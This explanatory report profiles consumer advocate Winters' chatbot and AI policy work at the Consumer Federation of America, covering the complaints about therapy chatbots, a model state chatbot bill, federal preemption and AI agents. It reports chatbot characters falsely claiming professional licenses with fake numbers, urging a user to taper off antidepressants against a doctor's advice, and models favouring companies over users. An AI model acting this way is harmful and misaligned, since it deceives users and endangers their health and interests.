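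## What has Winters done at the Consumer Federation of America?

In mid-January 2025, days before President Trump revoked the AI order that Winters had worked on at the Justice Department, Winters started a newsletter about state law for the Consumer Federation of America (CFA). In the first issue, he said his priorities for the year were restrictions on data brokers, privacy laws with data minimization that would limit advertising based on tracking, and disclosure and control of AI's environmental impact. They also included better laws on nonconsensual images, video and audio, and transparency rules for all automated systems. Most of these remedies had already appeared in EPIC's 2023 paper on generative AI.

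Twenty states had comprehensive privacy laws by then, but Winters thought many of them favored industry. Only Colorado had a comprehensive AI law, and he said legislators were expected to change it. He looked for allies in both parties, praising a New York Democrat's bill on commercial AI and parts of an Illinois Republican's plan for a state privacy agency.

Chatbots were not on his list. Within six months they had become a large part of his work.

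### Therapy chatbots

On June 10, 2025, CFA and 21 other groups asked the Federal Trade Commission, and the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state and D.C., to investigate Character.AI and Meta. Both companies let users create chatbot characters, and some of the most popular characters posed as therapists. Winters signed the complaint, CFA's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025).

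CFA had tested the most popular therapy character on each service. Character.AI's, which had 46 million interactions, claimed two counseling credentials but refused to give a license number, citing ethical reasons. Meta's offered license details for D.C., New York and Maryland, and then for 33 other jurisdictions. Both characters promised confidentiality, although the privacy policies let the companies use what people typed for purposes such as marketing.

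In its most useful test, CFA created a "trauma therapist" character on Character.AI and described it as unlicensed. In conversation, the character still claimed to have a North Carolina license and gave a number that matched nobody in the state social work board's records. This weakens a defense under Section 230, which shields online services from liability for other people's content. Character.AI could normally blame the user who wrote a misleading character, but CFA had written that this one was unlicensed, so the false claim must have come from the company's model. One conversation can't show how often this happened, but it is enough to support the legal argument.

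Winters returned to the subject in January 2026 with Ellen Hengesbach of the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer research group. In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI. Their test user talked about mental health and taking an antidepressant. The chatbots at first discouraged stopping the medication abruptly. As the conversations went on, two came to support tapering off it and wrote personalized plans, and one of those two told the user to follow its advice instead of the doctor's. All five said the conversations were confidential.

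A test of five characters shows that these failures can happen, but not how common they are or whether therapy chatbots do more harm than good. Hengesbach and Winters acknowledged a study in which people using a specially designed therapy bot reported less anxiety and depression. They also cited an estimate that there are 1,600 Americans with anxiety or depression for every available provider, so for some users the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no help at all. Winters was less careful when he summarized the work that July in *The AI Deception Machine*, his written testimony to a Senate committee. He wrote that "the chatbots" had encouraged lower doses and urged users to disregard their doctor, without mentioning that only some of the five had done so (Winters, 2026).

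Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's owner in May 2026. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) asked for an order to stop the company from practicing medicine unlawfully, under a state law that doesn't require proof that anyone was injured. According to CFA's *CFA Applauds Pennsylvania for Enforcing Their Unlawful Practice of Medicine Laws*, one of the company's chatbots had posed as a psychiatrist and given a fake Pennsylvania license number. The lawsuit closely matches what CFA had asked for in its complaint, which it had sent to Pennsylvania officials. But journalists had reported the same behavior before CFA complained, so the state may have acted for other reasons.

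### The People-First Chatbot Bill

Laws on licensing and deception work well against a chatbot that claims to be a psychiatrist, but they are less useful against one that gives dangerous advice without claiming credentials, or against a company that uses people's conversations to choose advertisements. On January 21, 2026, CFA released a model bill to cover these cases too, which it had drafted with EPIC and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. The named authors are Winters, EPIC's Kara Williams and Fairplay's Brendan Bouffard.

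*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) defines a chatbot as any automated system that generates text, audio, images or video in a way that simulates conversation. Winters had defended this kind of broad definition at EPIC. It would probably cover an airline's scripted help window as well as ChatGPT. The bill's duties apply to anyone who creates, distributes or otherwise makes a chatbot available, and they protect users of any age.

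Many of the duties concern data. A company could not sell chat logs or use them to target advertisements. It could not train its models on what minors typed, and it would need adults' specific consent to train on what they typed. It could use personal data from outside the chat only with consent and when a user's request required it. Governments would need a wiretap warrant to demand the logs.

Other duties address the problems CFA found with therapy characters. Companies could not imply that a chatbot's output came from a licensed professional or that a conversation was confidential. They would have to tell users they were talking to a chatbot before the first reply, every hour after that, and whenever a user asked.

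In June, Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) published a revised *People-First Chatbot Bill* with more protection for minors. If a company knew or should have known that a user was under 18, it would have to disable any feature that created an unreasonable risk of death, attempted suicide, psychiatric emergency, emotional dependence or compulsive use. The revision also cut the maximum time for keeping chat logs from ten years to five. It was milder in other places, such as limiting only emotional profiling instead of profiling of personality and behavior in general.

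The liability section, the most ambitious part, classifies chatbots as products and makes the provider liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care. This would remove the obstacle to product liability claims that EPIC had seen in *Rodgers v. Christie*.

The bill also has a private right of action, which would let users sue over violations of the privacy and disclosure rules without proving a financial loss. They could collect $5,000 for each privacy violation, or $5,000 in total for all disclosure violations, or their actual damages if those were higher. Only officials could sue to enforce the safety assessments and the rules on features for minors, though an injured user could still sue under the liability section.

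### Objections and progress in the states

More than 70 organizations endorsed the model, including National Nurses United, the National Farmers Union, Oxfam America and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, according to CFA's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026). However, McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules that exempted some of their key products.

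The model bill's liability section is easy to criticize because it doesn't mention defects, which product liability law usually requires even where it doesn't require carelessness. A user who pulled a muscle while following sound exercise advice might have a claim, possibly against a small shop that had installed another company's chatbot. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which endorsed the bill, argued in a statement published by EPIC that clear standards would help companies understand their responsibilities. That is true of the data rules, but a company can't easily plan for liability that doesn't depend on whether it did anything wrong.

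Damages could also reach $5 billion if a company used the chats of a million people to target advertisements and owed each of them $5,000. Some legislators have chosen a weaker remedy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act*, a bill whose definition of a chatbot closely follows the model's, and a New Jersey bill would let harmed users seek actual damages. This protects companies from ruinous lawsuits, but it weakens the privacy rules, because a person whose chats a company misused may have lost no money.

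Companies could also object to the bill on free-speech grounds, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words and limits the notices a state can require. Winters and his coauthors wrote that they had drafted the bill to withstand constitutional challenges. Its ban on false claims of a license is probably safe because it resembles ordinary consumer protection law, but liability for any injury that a chatbot's words cause is riskier. In its 2025 complaint, CFA cited a ruling against Character.AI as affirming that the company's model was a product and that the First Amendment did not cover the output. But the judge was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, so the question remained open. In March 2026, EPIC (2026) warned Maryland senators that another chatbot measure, H.B. 952, was ineffective as drafted and exposed the state to significant litigation.

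By July 2026, legislators had introduced versions of the model in Arizona, Illinois, Kansas, Louisiana, Maryland, South Carolina and Vermont, according to CFA's *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026). Later that month, Winters put the number at nine states. CFA's announcement did not mention any state passing a version. Democratic Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced the federal version, H.R. 9619, that prompted the announcement. The bill's supporters included the American Federation of Teachers and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group.

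New Jersey's version, A5607, cleared an Assembly committee 5–1–1 on October 19. It would generally limit storage of chat logs to two years. Giella (2026) reported in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that in mid-November the bill was before the Appropriations Committee and still needed votes in both chambers. Ross Barnes, a British AI consultant, told Giella that treating chatbots as products was the right instinct, but that rules should not freeze the technology as it is today. The model bill partly addresses this concern by letting a state's attorney general update the rules.

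### The fight over preemption

In spring 2025, the House passed a budget bill that threatened this state work. It would have barred states from enforcing laws on AI and automated decisions for ten years. In *CFA AI & Privacy Top 10*, Winters called the moratorium "written purely to benefit tech companies" and argued that it violated federalism. He cited an Institute for Family Studies poll in which 55% of voters opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium.

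Three weeks later, the White House published an AI plan that would limit some federal funds to states without "onerous" regulation. Winters called this an attempt to revive a "soundly defeated" measure in *CFA's Statement on America's AI Action Plan* (2025). On March 20, 2026, the White House released a national policy framework that again favored federal preemption. Winters told the press through CFA that he welcomed its stated aims of protecting people from AI scams and children from data abuse, but he thought its positions on preemption and enforcement outweighed them. He also wanted more money for consumer protection agencies, which the administration had been cutting.

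Supporters of a single federal standard have a serious case. Companies offer the same chatbot in every state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) reports that legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and describes the result as increasingly fragmented. A large company can hire lawyers to follow 50 sets of rules, but a new competitor may not be able to. Companies may also build to the strictest state's standard, as Barnes predicted. Then New Jersey's legislature would in effect write the rules for people in Texas, who can't vote for its members.

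Winters had called state law "a bit of a muddy patchwork" in his first newsletter. The model bill could add to that patchwork, since states are invited to change it. The New Jersey bill's limit on chat logs already differs from the limit in either version of the model bill.

Winters thinks Congress should set a minimum and let states go further. In June 2026, CFA and more than 130 other organizations opposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal bill that would have limited state laws. They wrote in a letter that they were "not against a national approach to AI" (*CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress*, 2026). Winters repeated the argument to the Senate in July, adding that Congress could resolve conflicts between state laws by setting a strong national minimum.

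This was a convincing reply to the 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked state laws without replacing their protections. It is less convincing against a strong federal law. A federal minimum standard improves the weakest states' rules, but companies would still have to follow different laws wherever states went beyond it. Winters's approach lets states respond to new problems before Congress does, but its supporters have to accept some of that inconsistency.

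At the start of December 2026, states could still pass their own AI laws. Congress was considering three major proposals on the most advanced AI, none of which would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

### Scams

Much of Winters's Senate testimony concerned fraud against older people. He described a "scam stack" of businesses that each make fraud easier. Data brokers help scammers find targets, AI tools write the messages or copy a relative's voice, social media companies deliver the advertisements, and payment services move the money. His example of a data broker was Epsilon, a marketing company that sold lists of vulnerable elderly people to scammers and in 2021 agreed to pay victims $127.5 million. He asked Congress for data minimization, strict limits on data brokers and a private right of action, much as he had asked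 the states in January 2025. He also wanted companies to verify a person's consent before letting anyone clone their voice.

Winters said losses had "absolutely exploded" since generative AI became widely available, but the FBI figures he gave don't show that. Reported losses nearly doubled from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $6.9 billion in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They rose by about 67% from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $20.9 billion in 2025, so the percentage growth slowed even as the dollar amounts climbed. AI may still have made matters worse, and CFA had shown that ChatGPT would write scam messages aimed at a person with suspected dementia. But the totals alone can't separate AI's effect from that of other causes, such as cryptocurrency.

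### Kitchen-table policy and AI agents

On September 22, 2026, CFA published *Kitchen Table AI Policy*, a broader program that it presented as its own proposal for dealing with harm that AI is doing now. Its themes are privacy, personal autonomy, fairness, safety, affordability and "sanity". Winters's introduction to the 2023 EPIC paper also emphasized present harms, while affordability reflects CFA's older concern with household costs.

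Two years after he joined CFA, Winters wrote an October 13 article for the group, *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as buying groceries. Winters argued that they are ideal for surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set a different price for each customer. He wrote that agents get more data, trust and access than earlier tools, with less responsibility. For example, an agent might have access to an email showing that its user must fly to a funeral on Friday. If the airline got that information, it could charge the user more.

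Agents could also help consumers. Van Loo (2026), in *Consumer Agents*, argued that shopping assistants could find people better deals, but that Amazon and other companies were using lawsuits and technical barriers to keep them out. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* described an agent negotiating a cheaper subscription and argued that existing law on electronic transactions would make the deal binding. Customers who refused to use agents would avoid one way of leaking their data, but they would have to find these deals themselves.

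The outcome depends largely on whose interests the agent serves. There is some evidence for Winters's suspicion. Groundwork Collaborative's *Lindsay Owens Asks "How Do We Stop AI Agents"* describes an op-ed that cited a study by researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington, who tested how AI models behaved when advertising and corporate incentives were involved. The researchers found that every current model they tested showed risky behavior that favored the company over the user.

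Winters's legislative proposal is more moderate than his headline. In July he had asked Congress to require that agents act in their users' interest and protect sensitive information. An agent that met this standard could be useful to consumers, especially if it shopped around without telling sellers who the customer was.
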